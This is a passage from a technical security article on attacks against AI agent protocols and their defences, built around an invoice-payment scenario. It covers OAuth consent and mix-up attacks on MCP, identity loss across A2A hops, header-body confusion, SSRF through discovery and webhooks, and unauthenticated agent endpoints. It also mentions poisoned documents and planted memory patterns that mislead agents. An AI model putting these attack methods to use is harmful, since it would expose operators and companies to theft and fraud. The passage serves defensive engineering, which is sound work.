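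1. The accountant connects a genuine agent through the proxy and approves access on the accounting service's consent page. The service sets a cookie to remember that this browser has approved the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using a feature that lets any program register itself automatically. As the address for receiving authorisation codes, the attacker gives a server of their own.
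3. The attacker sends the accountant a link that begins an authorisation request for the new client.
4. The accountant clicks it. The accounting service recognises the cookie and the proxy's familiar client ID, and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy issues an authorisation code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's server.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads the company's accounts through the proxy.

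The proxy is the confused deputy, because it applies the accountant's consent for one client to another. PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker started the request and knows the secret.

To fix this, the proxy must itself ask each user to consent to each client before it sends the browser to the accounting service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the one the client registered. The proxy uses a cookie to recognise the browser when it returns from the accounting service, and it must not set that cookie until the user has approved. If it sets the cookie when the consent page loads, an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the page.

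### Changes in the July 2026 revision

The current revision of MCP tightened several of these steps. The MCP release candidate announcement emphasises mix-up attacks, which it describes as more common in MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

Suppose the invoice agent also uses a currency-conversion tool run by an attacker. The tool's metadata directs the agent to an authorisation server that the attacker also runs. When the agent opens that server's login address in the accountant's browser, the server immediately redirects the browser to the payments company's real login page. The accountant recognises the page and approves the request. The real authorisation server returns a code to the agent, but the agent started the login with the attacker's server, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret there. The attacker may then be able to exchange them for a token to the payments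 server.

The defence is a parameter called `iss`, in which an authorisation server identifies itself when it returns the code. The agent records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser. Under the new rules, if the response contains `iss`, the agent must compare its value with the recorded issuer character by character and reject the response if they differ. If `iss` is missing, the agent rejects the response only if the expected server's metadata indicates that `iss` will be included.

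That exception leaves a gap because, in a mix-up attack, the expected server belongs to the attacker, who will not promise to send `iss`. The check therefore protects the accountant only if the payments company's authorisation server sends `iss`, which MCP currently recommends but does not require. A future revision is expected to require it, but operators of honest authorisation servers have good reason to send it now.

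The revision also clarified that credentials belong to the authorisation server that issued them. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires clients to store registered credentials under the issuer's identifier and never to use them with another issuer. Otherwise, someone who altered the payments server's metadata could point the agent to a new authorisation server and collect the agent's client secret.

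Finally, the revision deprecated dynamic client registration, the automatic feature that the attacker used against the proxy. Its preferred replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is now an HTTPS address, where the client's developer publishes a short description:

```
{"client_id": "https://supplier.example/invoice-agent.json",
 "client_name": "Supplier invoice agent",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://supplier.example/callback"]}
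```

The authorisation server fetches this document, checks that its `client_id` exactly matches the document's address, and sends authorisation codes only to a redirect address listed in the document. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, trust then comes from the client's domain. An authorisation server can accept any client with an HTTPS address or only those on approved domains.

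This makes it harder to impersonate the supplier's agent, but an attacker can still publish a document on their own domain. A proxy that accepts every domain would probably still be vulnerable to the consent-cookie attack unless it also asked for consent for each client. The documents also give weak protection to desktop programs that receive codes on loopback, because another program on the same machine can copy the client ID and listen there. Dynamic registration will not disappear at once, because Model Context Protocol guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

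### Losing the employee between hops

The invoice agent's token identifies the supplier's accountant. It proves that the supplier may use the payments server, but not that anyone at the manufacturer agreed to pay. The employee's identity is missing one hop earlier, because in A2A each agent authenticates only its immediate caller, and the messages have no standard field for the person who started the job.

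Lotfi and colleagues identified this as a flaw in the A2A specification using A2ABreak, a tool that converts the specification's text into a state machine and searches it for attacks. A state machine lists the conditions an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Language models first extracted 929 statements from the specification, in separate passes for data definitions and rules of behaviour. Of these, 283 described states or transitions, and the tool used them to build a graph with 38 states and 245 transitions. It then removed duplicates, leaving 37 states and 76 transitions. The researchers checked the results between stages.

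The tool then looked for missing checks, assuming that every party follows all the requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. Any attack that still works must therefore come from a gap in the specification, not from a developer's mistake. The results do not indicate how many deployed agents are vulnerable, because some operators will have added protections that A2A never mentions and others will have left out ones that it recommends.

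Five runs produced 17 distinct candidate attacks, and an automated check rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16 and confirmed 11. They discarded one as a duplicate and four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 were valid, a precision of 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model only the specification. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

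The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that the tool found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%, so the researchers seem to have measured recall only against the tool's own candidates. The tool may well have missed some flaws, but the number is unknown. In a test on 14 other protocols with known state machines, it recovered 210 of 297 transitions.

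Two of the 11 flaws concern Agent Cards, one concerns starting a task, four concern running it, and four arise when an agent pauses to ask for something. The flaws include shared conversation contexts with no owner, streams that continue after a client loses permission, and unverified webhook addresses. Lotfi and colleagues call one of the flaws in pausing "multi-hop identity loss".

Suppose the invoice agent delegates a currency conversion to a third agent, run by a bank. The bank's agent needs a credential from the employee, so it puts its task into the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, and the agents relay the request back to the employee. The message doesn't show which agent made the request, whom that agent is acting for or how many hops separate them. The employee sees a request from the company's own purchasing agent and obtains the credential. The service that issues it has no information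 about the chain either. A dishonest invoice agent can keep a copy of the credential when passing it back down the chain, and use it later. A2A requires agents to protect such credentials, but nobody along the chain can enforce this because A2A doesn't identify the agent that should receive them.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A carry a signed record of the originator and every agent in the chain, and that each authorisation request include it. They also propose that the credential work only at one service and only with the key of the agent that requested it, which would make the invoice agent's copy useless. As with their proposal for examining skills, adding the record prevented the attack in a formal model.

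The researchers who built A2ABreak also judged its findings, so outside confirmation would be valuable. They reported identity loss and the flaw in conversation contexts to A2A's maintainers. According to the paper, the project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with the researchers on changes to the specification. This suggests the committee takes these two findings seriously, although the paper does not include its reply or its view of the other nine.

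### Exchanging the token at each hop

The payments server needs a token that identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them. RFC 8693, the standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a service trade the token it received for a new one suited to the next call. On the first hop, the purchasing agent sends the invoice agent this token:

```
{"iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
 "sub": "employee-417@manufacturer.example",
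 "aud": "https://invoices.supplier.example",
 "scope": "bills:settle",
 "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the employee and the `act` claim identifies the actor, the program working on the employee's behalf. The invoice agent cannot use this token at the payments server because the audience is wrong. It therefore sends the token to the payments company's authorisation server, along with evidence of its own identity:

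```
grant_type      token exchange
subject_token   <the token above>
actor_token     <a token that identifies the invoice agent>
resource        https://payments.example/mcp
scope           invoices:pay
```

If the authorisation server trusts the manufacturer's tokens and its policy allows the exchange, it issues a token for the second hop:

```
{"iss": "https://login.payments.example",
 "sub": "employee-417@manufacturer.example",
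 "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
 "scope": "invoices:pay",
 "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}}}
```

The outer actor is the current caller, and the nested actor is the previous one. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They also allow impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` claim and the payments server cannot distinguish the invoice agent from the employee. Impersonation is simpler, but investigators of a fraudulent payment would find it logged as the employee's.

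Each exchange adds a request to an authorisation server, which has to be available whenever an agent delegates. The server should authenticate whoever makes the request, or a thief with one stolen token could exchange it for others. The standard doesn't link the new token closely to the old one, so if the manufacturer revokes the employee's token after the exchange, the invoice agent's token may continue to work until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

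The standard does not require each agent in the chain of actors to sign its own step, so the payments server has to trust the authorisation server's account of the earlier hops. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that previous actors are "informational only". A server may base its access decision on the employee and the invoice agent, but not on whether the purchasing agent appears between them. To fix this, the paper defines six ways to preserve and validate the path, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor. Both proposals are still drafts.

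Trust between the companies is the larger practical obstacle. The payments company must agree in advance to accept the manufacturer's tokens and know how to interpret them. This is manageable for two firms that already share a payment provider, but much harder for an agent that has just found an unfamiliar supplier through its Agent Card.

### Transaction tokens inside each company

A payment typically passes through several internal services, such as a fraud checker and a ledger, after it reaches the payments server. An intruder in one of these services could change the amount or invent a payment. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a token that describes one particular transaction and travels with it unchanged. The payments server requests it from the company's internal token service, which might issue this:

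```
{"aud": "payments.example",
 "txn": "<unique transaction number>",
 "sub": "employee-417@manufacturer.example",
 "req_wl": "mcp-server.payments.example",
 "scope": "invoice.pay",
 "tctx": {"bill": "P-118", "eur": 4200, "payee": "supplier"},
 "iat": <now>,
 "exp": <one minute from now>}
```

The `req_wl` claim identifies the workload that requested the token, and `tctx` holds the details that must not change. Because the token service signs the token, the ledger can detect an altered amount. The token supplements the usual authentication between services.

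A transaction token is valid only inside one trust domain, which here means one company. The full purchase would therefore use a different token at each stage:

| Stage | Token | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the manufacturer | Transaction token with the bill and amount | `manufacturer.example` |
| Purchasing agent to invoice agent | Access token | `invoices.supplier.example` |
| Inside the supplier | New transaction token | `supplier.example` |
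| Invoice agent to payments server | Access token | `payments.example/mcp` |
| Inside the payments company | New transaction token | `payments.example` |

The IETF's *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), another draft, describes how to exchange a transaction token for a grant that can be used at the next company. Each company must run its own token service, and each transfer again depends on an agreement between the two companies.

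A thief can also replay a transaction token. Services can reject transaction numbers they have already seen, but this has the same shared-memory problem as DPoP proofs. A more serious weakness is that the token protects only the details that the token service received. If the invoice agent wrongly asks for 4,900 euros, the payments company may issue a valid transaction token for that amount, and the token will pass the ledger's check because nobody has changed it.

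### Chains of signed delegations

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, takes a different approach and lets the agents write the delegation record themselves. AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, uses a token made of signed blocks. Each agent that delegates a task adds a block, which can reduce the permissions in the previous blocks but never extend them. For the purchase, with budgets in cents, the token might contain:

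```
Block 0, signed by the manufacturer's login system
   scope:     [tool:get_invoice, tool:pay_invoice]
   budget:    500000
   max_depth: 2
   expires:   in 30 minutes

Block 1, signed by the purchasing agent
   delegate:  aip:web:supplier.example/invoice-agent
   scope:     [tool:pay_invoice]
   budget:    420000
   context:   "settle bill P-118"
```

The purchasing agent sends both blocks to the invoice agent in the A2A task's metadata, and the invoice agent forwards them to the payments server in an HTTP header. If the invoice agent delegated the job again, it would first add its own block. The payments server looks up the manufacturer's public key, verifies every signature, and checks the requested tool, the expiry time and the number of delegations. No authorisation server takes part. When the job is done, the invoice agent can add a final block with its own account of the result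 and the cost, but the block doesn't prove that the account is accurate.

OAuth token exchange can record the original chain in the `act` claim, so Prakash overstates the case in arguing that it keeps no record. AIP's real advantages are that each agent signs its own step and that an agent can narrow a token without asking the issuer.

AIP adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten trials in which one agent delegated to another using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, except for the calls to Google's model, so they do not measure AIP's performance between companies.

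The security results provide limited evidence. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and the repetition adds nothing because checks of this kind give the same answer every time. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. In the other two, an agent delegated too many times or left the reason for its delegation blank, which breaks rules that AIP itself introduced. Prakash did not compare AIP with a complete OAuth system and lists that as future work.

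AIP also has no working system for revoking tokens and relies on them expiring in under an hour. Someone who copies a token may be able to replay it until it expires. AIP's verifier does not keep a running total of spending against the budget, so two payments of 4,200 euros could each pass the check unless the payments server keeps a record of the earlier one. Adoption may be the biggest hurdle, since the manufacturer, the supplier and the payments company would all have to support a protocol that neither MCP nor A2A includes.

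### Catching an inflated bill

Suppose the dishonest supplier now requests 4,900 euros instead of 4,200. The three repairs give the payments server different information with which to stop it:

| Repair | Does it reveal the overcharge? | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | No, if the token contains only a scope such as `invoices:pay` | An exchange at every hop, and trust between authorisation servers | Earlier actors are not reliable evidence, and revocation may not carry over |
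| Transaction tokens | Only if someone changes the amount inside the company | A token service in every company | Crossing between companies, and replay |
| AIP | Yes, if the payments server compares the charge with the 420000 limit | New software at all three companies | Revocation, replay and repeated charges |

For companies that already use OAuth, token exchange is probably the most practical way to carry the employee's identity to the payments server. The amount needs separate protection. The manufacturer could, for example, register the approved bill, payee and amount directly with the payments company before the purchasing agent contacts the supplier. The payments server can then compare each charge with that record and mark the bill as paid after the first. This works with any kind of token the invoice agent presents.

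The employee should approve the record on a page that the purchasing agent cannot fill in or submit. An agent already misled by a poisoned document can request a delegation for the wrong payee, and every token in the chain will then be valid for a payment the employee never intended.

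## Attacks on HTTP endpoints and webhooks

A narrowly scoped token protects the payments server only if the server requires a token on every request. Some agent software has shipped with endpoints that require no credentials. Other servers check the token but trust the wrong part of the request, or fetch any URL an untrusted sender supplies.

### Routes without authentication

A route is the combination of HTTP method and path that selects which code a server runs. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, included an older API server with two of them. `GET /agents` listed the operator's agents, and `POST /chat` ran the workflow that the operator had defined in a file called `agents.yaml`. According to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, both routes depended on a function named `check_auth()`. The code fixed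 `AUTH_ENABLED` at `False`, and with that value the function approved every request:

```
check_auth():
   authentication is off (the default)  ->  allow
   authentication is on                 ->  compare the token
```

When an operator started the server directly, it listened on all the machine's network interfaces, so anyone who could reach port 8080 could run the workflow. A reviewer looking for routes without a check could easily have missed the flaw, because the check existed but had no effect.

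The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, affected PraisonAI versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and the maintainers fixed it in 4.6.34. The same weak default also appeared in PraisonAI's deployment tools, whose sample configuration combined an open network address with `auth_enabled: false`. Seven weeks after the first advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) covered the command `praisonai deploy --type api`, which generated a new server with authentication off. Developers who fix a default need to search for every template and generator that repeats it.

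*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes how quickly attackers responded to the flaw's disclosure, based on what the security company Sysdig saw on its monitoring systems. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May, and 3 hours 44 minutes later, at 17:40, a scanner identifying itself as `CVE-Detector/1.0` requested `GET /agents` without a credential. The scanner made two passes of about 70 requests each. The first looked for common leaks such as exposed password files, and the second looked for agent frameworks and MCP servers. It never sent `POST /chat`, so it confirmed the flaw but ran no workflow.

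The 3 hours 44 minutes run from GitHub's advisory, but GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, dates the public CVE record to 8 May. Whoever ran the scanner may therefore have had three days to prepare. Clark advises operators to check their model bills from 11 May onward, but 8 May would be a safer starting date. The server's logs help little, because a successful request without a token looks the same in them as a legitimate one.

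Ruflo, a program that coordinates coding agents, had a similar flaw with worse consequences. According to *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Ruflo's default deployment exposed `POST /mcp` and `POST /mcp/:group` without authentication. One of the tools behind those routes ran terminal commands. An attacker could use it to get a shell in the container, read the operator's API keys for model providers, and plant false patterns in the database the agents learn from. Version 3.16.3 fixed the flaw. In an assessment dated 9 July and included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate it and gain total control of the vulnerable component.

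According to OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026), the `/bridge` route in MCP Connect, a bridge to MCP servers, ran operating system commands for any caller unless the operator had set a token. No token was set by default.

These programs all failed open, meaning that a missing setting granted access. A server that fails closed refuses to start without a credential, or generates a random one and prints it. It also listens only on loopback until someone deliberately changes that, as PraisonAI's newer server does. The developer can put the authentication check in front of the router so that it covers new routes by default. An automated test can send a request without a token to each route of a default installation and fail unless every response is 401.

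### When the headers and body disagree

An operator may also want to control which operations an authenticated caller can perform. URL rules cannot do this for MCP, because every call goes to the same URL.

A gateway, meaning a server that filters traffic on its way to other servers, used to have to parse each message to see which tool a client was calling. The Model Context Protocol's developers proposed repeating the method and tool names in headers mainly to avoid this work. They considered putting the operation in the URL path instead, but that would have required a major update to every existing server. Since the July 2026 revision, every request must have an `Mcp-Method` header. Requests that run a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt must also have an `Mcp-Name` header.

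A client can, however, write one name in the header and another in the body. Suppose the supplier has a reporting agent that may look up bills but not pay them, and the payments company relies on its gateway alone to enforce this:

```
Rule for the reporting agent
   Mcp-Method is tools/call and Mcp-Name is get_invoice  ->  forward
   anything else                                         ->  403
```

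An intruder takes over the reporting agent and sends this request:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Mcp-Name: get_invoice
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "pay_invoice", ...}}
```

The gateway reads `get_invoice` in the header and forwards the request, but the payments server reads `pay_invoice` in the body. If the server acts on the body without checking the header, it makes a payment that the gateway's rule forbids, while the gateway logs a harmless lookup. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri call this a protocol confusion attack in *The New MCP Specification*. To prevent it, the server must reject requests in which the two names differ. The Model Context Protocol specifies status 400 and the error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`, for the rejection. The comparison has to happen at the server, because only the server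 determines which name it acts on.

The intruder might next declare an older version of MCP, in which clients did not send these headers. A server that supports both versions has no reason to check the headers on an old-style request. The database company pgEdge, for example, documents that its MCP server validates headers only on requests that use the new revision. This is reasonable for the server, but it leaves a gateway trusting a header that nobody has checked. The protocol's rules therefore recommend that a gateway which enforces policy through these headers also read `MCP-Protocol-Version` and refuse requests whose version is missing or too old.

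Encoded names can also get past a gateway's checks. HTTP headers can safely contain only plain ASCII, so clients must convert other names to Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as ASCII characters, and wrap them in a marker. The server decodes the name before comparing it with the one in the body. A gateway that blocks the literal text `pay_invoice` but doesn't decode names could let through an encoded copy, which the server would then accept as matching the body. Gateways that inspect names therefore have to decode them too. A list of permitted names is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any spelling it doesn't recognize.

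Whatever rule the gateway applies, the payments server should check that the caller's token allows the tool named in the request body. The gateway's rule is then a second barrier, and a mistake in it doesn't let an unauthorized payment through.

### Secrets in headers and claims in metadata

MCP also lets a tool's developer have individual arguments copied into headers. If the payments company marks a tool's `region` argument with `x-mcp-header`, clients must send its value in a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region`. A load balancer can then direct the call to the right data centre without parsing JSON.

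The same mechanism can expose secrets. If a developer marks an argument that contains an account number or an API key, every compliant client will copy it into a header. TLS hides headers from outsiders, but each proxy that decrypts the connection can read them, and many systems write headers to logs that far more people can access than can access the payments database. Encoding the value in Base64 doesn't protect it, because anyone can decode it. The Model Context Protocol advises against marking passwords, keys, tokens or personal data. Client developers could also warn the user when an argument with a name like `api_key` is about to go into a header.

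An agent's arguments may come from text that an attacker wrote. If a client copies such an argument into an HTTP header, a line break in it could end that header and start another that the attacker controls, so clients must encode control characters before they build the request. An encoded value can still be false, so when the payments server receives `Mcp-Param-Tenant: manufacturer`, it must confirm from the verified token that the caller is entitled to the manufacturer's data before using the header to select a database.

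MCP requests also contain a `_meta` object, which holds the client's name, protocol version and capabilities, plus any fields the client adds. The object has no signature of its own. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that sets fields marking it as authenticated and a member of the tenant `admin`. If a server trusted those fields, a single request with false values would give the client full access to another customer's account. Such fields are useful for debugging and statistics, but access decisions should use only the identity and permissions that the server has verified from the credential.

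### Requests to addresses that a peer supplies

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a program to send a request to a destination the attacker chose, usually one the attacker cannot reach directly. For instance, a web server inside a company's network might be able to contact an internal payroll service. Many cloud machines can also reach a metadata service at a fixed local address, which may return the machine's cloud credentials.

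The name comes from attacks on servers, but agents are often vulnerable as clients, because MCP and A2A require programs to follow addresses they have only just received:

| Address | Who supplies it | Who sends the request |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata document named in a 401 response | Tool server | MCP client |
| Authorisation server listed in that document | Tool server | MCP client |
| Token address in the authorisation server's metadata | Authorisation server | MCP client |
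| Client ID Metadata Document | MCP client | Authorisation server |
| Interface listed in an Agent Card | Remote agent | A2A client |
| Webhook for task updates | A2A client | Remote agent |

The first three addresses are part of OAuth discovery, the process an MCP client uses to find where to get a token. A malicious tool server only has to answer the client's first call with a 401 and an address inside the client's network, so the attack can succeed before any user has logged in or any model has chosen a tool. The client sends POST requests to the token address, and these can change data on an internal service as well as read it.

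Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, found that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs for MCP took the metadata address from the 401 response and fetched it without checking that it belonged to the server the client had contacted. The Python SDK compared the resulting document with the server's address only after sending the request. Anthropic closed Belt's report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking, and no public fix existed when Belt published. Vulners' *Spring AI MCP Security* describes a similar missing check in a security library for the Spring framework.

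Belt proposes that clients compare the scheme, host and port of the metadata address with those of the MCP server before fetching anything. This small change is worth making, but Belt overstates its effect in claiming that it "blocks every variant of this attack". A malicious server can host a valid metadata document on its own domain and list an internal address as its authorisation server, which the client will then contact. Honest companies often run their authorisation servers on a different domain from the MCP server, as the payments company does at `login.payments.example`, so the client cannot require the domains to match and must instead check where the authorisation server's address leads.

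An attacker usually doesn't see the internal service's response, which limits the damage. But the Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that error messages can reveal which internal addresses exist or include part of the response. Belt adds that a client with detailed logging may write cloud credentials to its logs.

An authorisation server that accepts Client ID Metadata Documents faces the same risk in reverse, because any unknown client can give it an address to fetch.

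### Webhooks aimed at someone else

A malicious A2A client could register the supplier's internal ledger as its webhook, and the invoice agent would send task updates to the ledger. The client also specifies which credentials the agent should present to the webhook, so it may control part of the request's headers as well as its destination.

The A2A Protocol specification requires agents to authenticate to webhooks, but only recommends that they reject loopback, link-local and private addresses and, where appropriate, keep a list of permitted destinations. *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, an issue by ishymko for A2A's Python SDK, proposes shared checking code for webhooks and Agent Cards so that developers don't have to write it twice.

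Blocking private addresses doesn't protect third parties on the public internet. An attacker could start thousands of tasks and register the same hospital's or shop's address as the webhook for all of them, and the agent running them would flood the victim with requests. It might also send the victim details of each task. The webhook address flaw that Lotfi and colleagues found therefore affects both availability and confidentiality. According to their analysis, it remains even when agents make all the recommended address checks.

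The agent still needs proof that the client controls the webhook address. *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, an earlier guide from the A2A Protocol project, describes a challenge in which the agent sends the webhook a small request containing a random value, and the webhook must return that value before the agent sends any task data. A hospital's website would not return the value, so the agent would refuse the registration. The specification's list of webhook duties omits this step, and Svix, a company that sells webhook delivery, criticises A2A for the omission. Because the challenge is a request to an unverified address, the agent should check for internal addresses before sending it and limit how many challenges each client can trigger.

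### Why one check of the hostname is not enough

Even if the invoice agent looks up `hooks.attacker.example`, finds a public address and approves the webhook, the attacker can still direct the later request to an internal machine. The attacker can change the domain's DNS record to point to an internal address before the agent connects, a technique related to DNS rebinding. The attacker's server can also respond with an HTTP redirect to an internal address, which many HTTP libraries follow automatically. There is plenty of time to set up either attack, because a client registers the webhook URL once and the agent may use it for days. A handwritten filter can also miss an internal IP address written in an unusual form, such as octal or hexadecimal.

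The agent therefore needs to repeat the check whenever it connects:

1. Accept only HTTPS, and use a well-tested library to parse the URL.
2. Resolve the hostname and reject the request if any of the resulting addresses is private, loopback, link-local or otherwise reserved.
3. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without a second DNS lookup, and verify the TLS certificate against the original hostname.
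4. Turn off automatic redirects. If the agent must follow one, put the new URL through the same steps.

If `hooks.attacker.example` resolves to an internal ledger's address, certificate checks will probably stop the agent from sending the POST. The ledger is unlikely to have a valid certificate for that hostname, so the handshake fails first. The attacker may still learn whether something is listening at that address.

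An egress proxy applies these steps in one place, which is easier than applying them in every library an agent uses. The operator sets the firewall to block the agent's direct connections to outside addresses, so its requests must go through the proxy. Without this rule, a library that ignores the proxy setting would bypass the protection. The proxy resolves the name, checks the address and opens the connection itself, so the address can't change between the check and the connection. Smokescreen is one such proxy named in the Model Context Protocol's guidance.

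If the supplier's agents notify only a few known customers, the proxy can allow just those customers' domains. If an agent must accept new customers automatically, the proxy can block internal destinations but cannot distinguish a customer's public webhook from a victim's public website, so the ownership challenge is still necessary.

### Authenticating the sender of a webhook

The purchasing agent's webhook accepts calls from outside, so it needs the same protection as any other route that does. An attacker who finds it could send a false report that the payment succeeded, or a false request for approval.

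A2A requires the receiver to verify the credentials it asked for when it registered the webhook. The simplest is a secret token that the sender repeats in a header, preferably a different token for each registration. Anyone who sees one notification can copy it, however. With HMAC, the two sides share a secret key, and the sender uses it to compute a checksum of the message that nobody without the key can produce. The sender can instead attach a token signed with its private key, which the receiver verifies with the matching public key:

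```
{"iss": "https://invoices.supplier.example",
 "aud": "https://hooks.manufacturer.example/a2a",
 "iat": <time of signing>,
 "exp": <two minutes later>,
 "jti": <unique identifier of this notification>,
 "taskId": "task-88"}
```

The receiver checks the signature, issuer and expiry time. It also confirms that `aud` contains its own address and that it started `task-88` with this supplier. As with signed Agent Cards, it should take the location of the public key from its own settings, not from the message.

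A signed token that follows the example in A2A's guide does not cover the body of the notification. An attacker with access to a proxy that decrypts the traffic could therefore keep the token and change "failed" to "completed" in the body. An HMAC over the whole body would reveal the change, as would a hash of the body inside the signed token.

An attacker who records a genuine notification can also send it again. As with DPoP proofs, a short lifetime and a record of recent `jti` values protect against this. Some repeats are legitimate retries, which A2A recommends after failed deliveries. If the purchasing agent processes a notification but its reply is lost, the invoice agent will send the notification again. The receiver should answer a repeat with a success code and take no further action, since an error would cause more retries.

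The receiver can also use the notification only as a prompt to check the task's status. In the guide's version of this pattern, the client verifies the notification, then sends the remote agent an ordinary authenticated "get task" request and acts on that response. A forged or replayed notification then causes an unnecessary lookup, but the purchasing agent still learns the true status. This adds one request per update, a small overhead where payments are involved.

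A2A doesn't prescribe a single signing method. As Svix points out, each developer of an A2A server has to design one, and each receiver has to support the method each server it works with uses. Until the project adopts a standard, companies will probably have to agree on the signing details along with their certificates.

### What an agent's authority adds

These attacks exploit mistakes that programmers have made for decades: leaving routes open, trusting client-supplied fields and fetching hostile URLs. Clark calls PraisonAI's default a "known anti-pattern", and Svix describes the webhook problem as "the classic SSRF shape". Most of the repairs would also look familiar to anyone who has secured an ordinary web application.

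The consequences depend on what the program behind the route can do, and people give agents broad powers so that they can handle tasks nobody planned in detail. PraisonAI's `POST /chat` ignored the text the caller sent, so a stranger could not give the agents new instructions, but could still start the operator's whole workflow repeatedly. According to Clark, such workflows commonly have tools for running code, reading files and making web requests. Even a harmless workflow costs the operator money on every run because it calls a paid model.

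This makes the severity of such flaws hard to score. OSV scores the first PraisonAI flaw at 7.3 out of 10, with low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the later flaw in the deployment command at 9.8, with high impact on all three. Differences between the two servers may explain part of the gap, but nobody can know the real impact without reading the operator's `agents.yaml`. An operator should judge the risk by the most damaging tool in the workflow, give each workflow only the tools and credentials it needs, and cap its spending.

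Recovery can take longer too. After an ordinary break-in, the operator installs the fix, replaces stolen keys and restores altered data. A Ruflo operator would also have to check the database the agents learn from, because a false pattern planted there could influence their decisions long after the upgrade to 3.16.3 fixed the vulnerability.

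## Attacks on gRPC services

Suppose the payments company also lets large customers call it over gRPC, through a service named `payments.Payments` with two methods, `GetInvoice` and `PayInvoice`. Each method has its own path, so an operator can allow one and forbid the other without parsing a message or relying on a header that repeats its contents. gRPC also has built-in support for certificates and tokens. Published flaws in gRPC software show that these features help little when a developer leaves the protections off, or when two parts of a server read the same request differently.

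### Where a gRPC server checks a call

When the invoice agent calls `PayInvoice`, several pieces of code help decide whether the payment goes ahead:

1. The two sides open a connection using channel credentials. This normally means TLS, with or without a client certificate.
2. The agent opens an HTTP/2 stream with the path `/payments.Payments/PayInvoice` and attaches call credentials, usually an OAuth token, as metadata.
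3. The server's router uses the path to find the handler, which is the function that makes the payment.
4. An interceptor, which is code that runs before the handler, verifies the token and checks whether this caller may use this method.
5. The decoder turns the binary message into an object that the handler can use.

In gRPC-Go, the Go implementation of gRPC, the server decodes the message of an ordinary single-response call before it runs the interceptor that checks the caller's token. A caller without a valid token can therefore reach any flaw in the decoder.

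Channel credentials apply to a whole connection, and call credentials apply to each call. According to gRPC's *Authentication*, a developer can combine the two so that the library attaches a token to every call on the connection. However, a program that reuses the combined credentials with a different server sends its token to that server, so the guide tells developers to send Google's tokens only to Google's services.

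gRPC libraries also have an insecure option, such as `add_insecure_port` in Python, which opens a port without TLS. The connection then loses encryption, protection against tampering and proof of the server's identity, and the server cannot request a client certificate. Interceptors still run, so the server can still demand a token, but anyone on the network path can copy it. Most gRPC libraries refuse to send call credentials over an unencrypted channel. A developer can get around this by adding the token as ordinary metadata, which the libraries generally don't block.

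In several languages, gRPC's own examples start with an insecure connection to `localhost`. This is reasonable for a first test on one machine, but it becomes unsafe when someone changes the address to one that other machines can reach and leaves the insecure option in place.

### What reflection reveals

Server reflection is an optional gRPC service that describes the other services on the same server. A client that doesn't already have the schema can use it to get the name of every service and method, and the fields of every message. Developers use reflection for debugging, often through the command-line tool `grpcurl`. In one third-party MCP server listed on PkgStats, reflection is off until the operator sets `ENABLE_GRPC_REFLECTION=1`.

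Reflection doesn't expose stored data or let a caller skip a check. It reveals little about an A2A agent, because A2A's schema is public. Someone attacking the payments company could learn more, and might discover a refund method that an engineer added for testing and forgot to protect. Operators can turn reflection off on servers that outsiders can reach, or require the same credentials for it as for other methods. The refund method needs fixing either way, since an attacker might learn its name from leaked code or an old client program.

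### A path without its slash

To stop the supplier's reporting agent from paying bills over gRPC, an engineer at the payments company writes this policy, in which the server applies deny rules first:

```
deny    caller: reporting-agent   path: /payments.Payments/PayInvoice
allow   caller: any               path: any
```

A gRPC path must begin with a slash. Before version 1.79.3, however, gRPC-Go's router also accepted paths without one and found the correct handler. The authorisation code compared the original text of the path with the rules, so the two parts of the server reached different conclusions:

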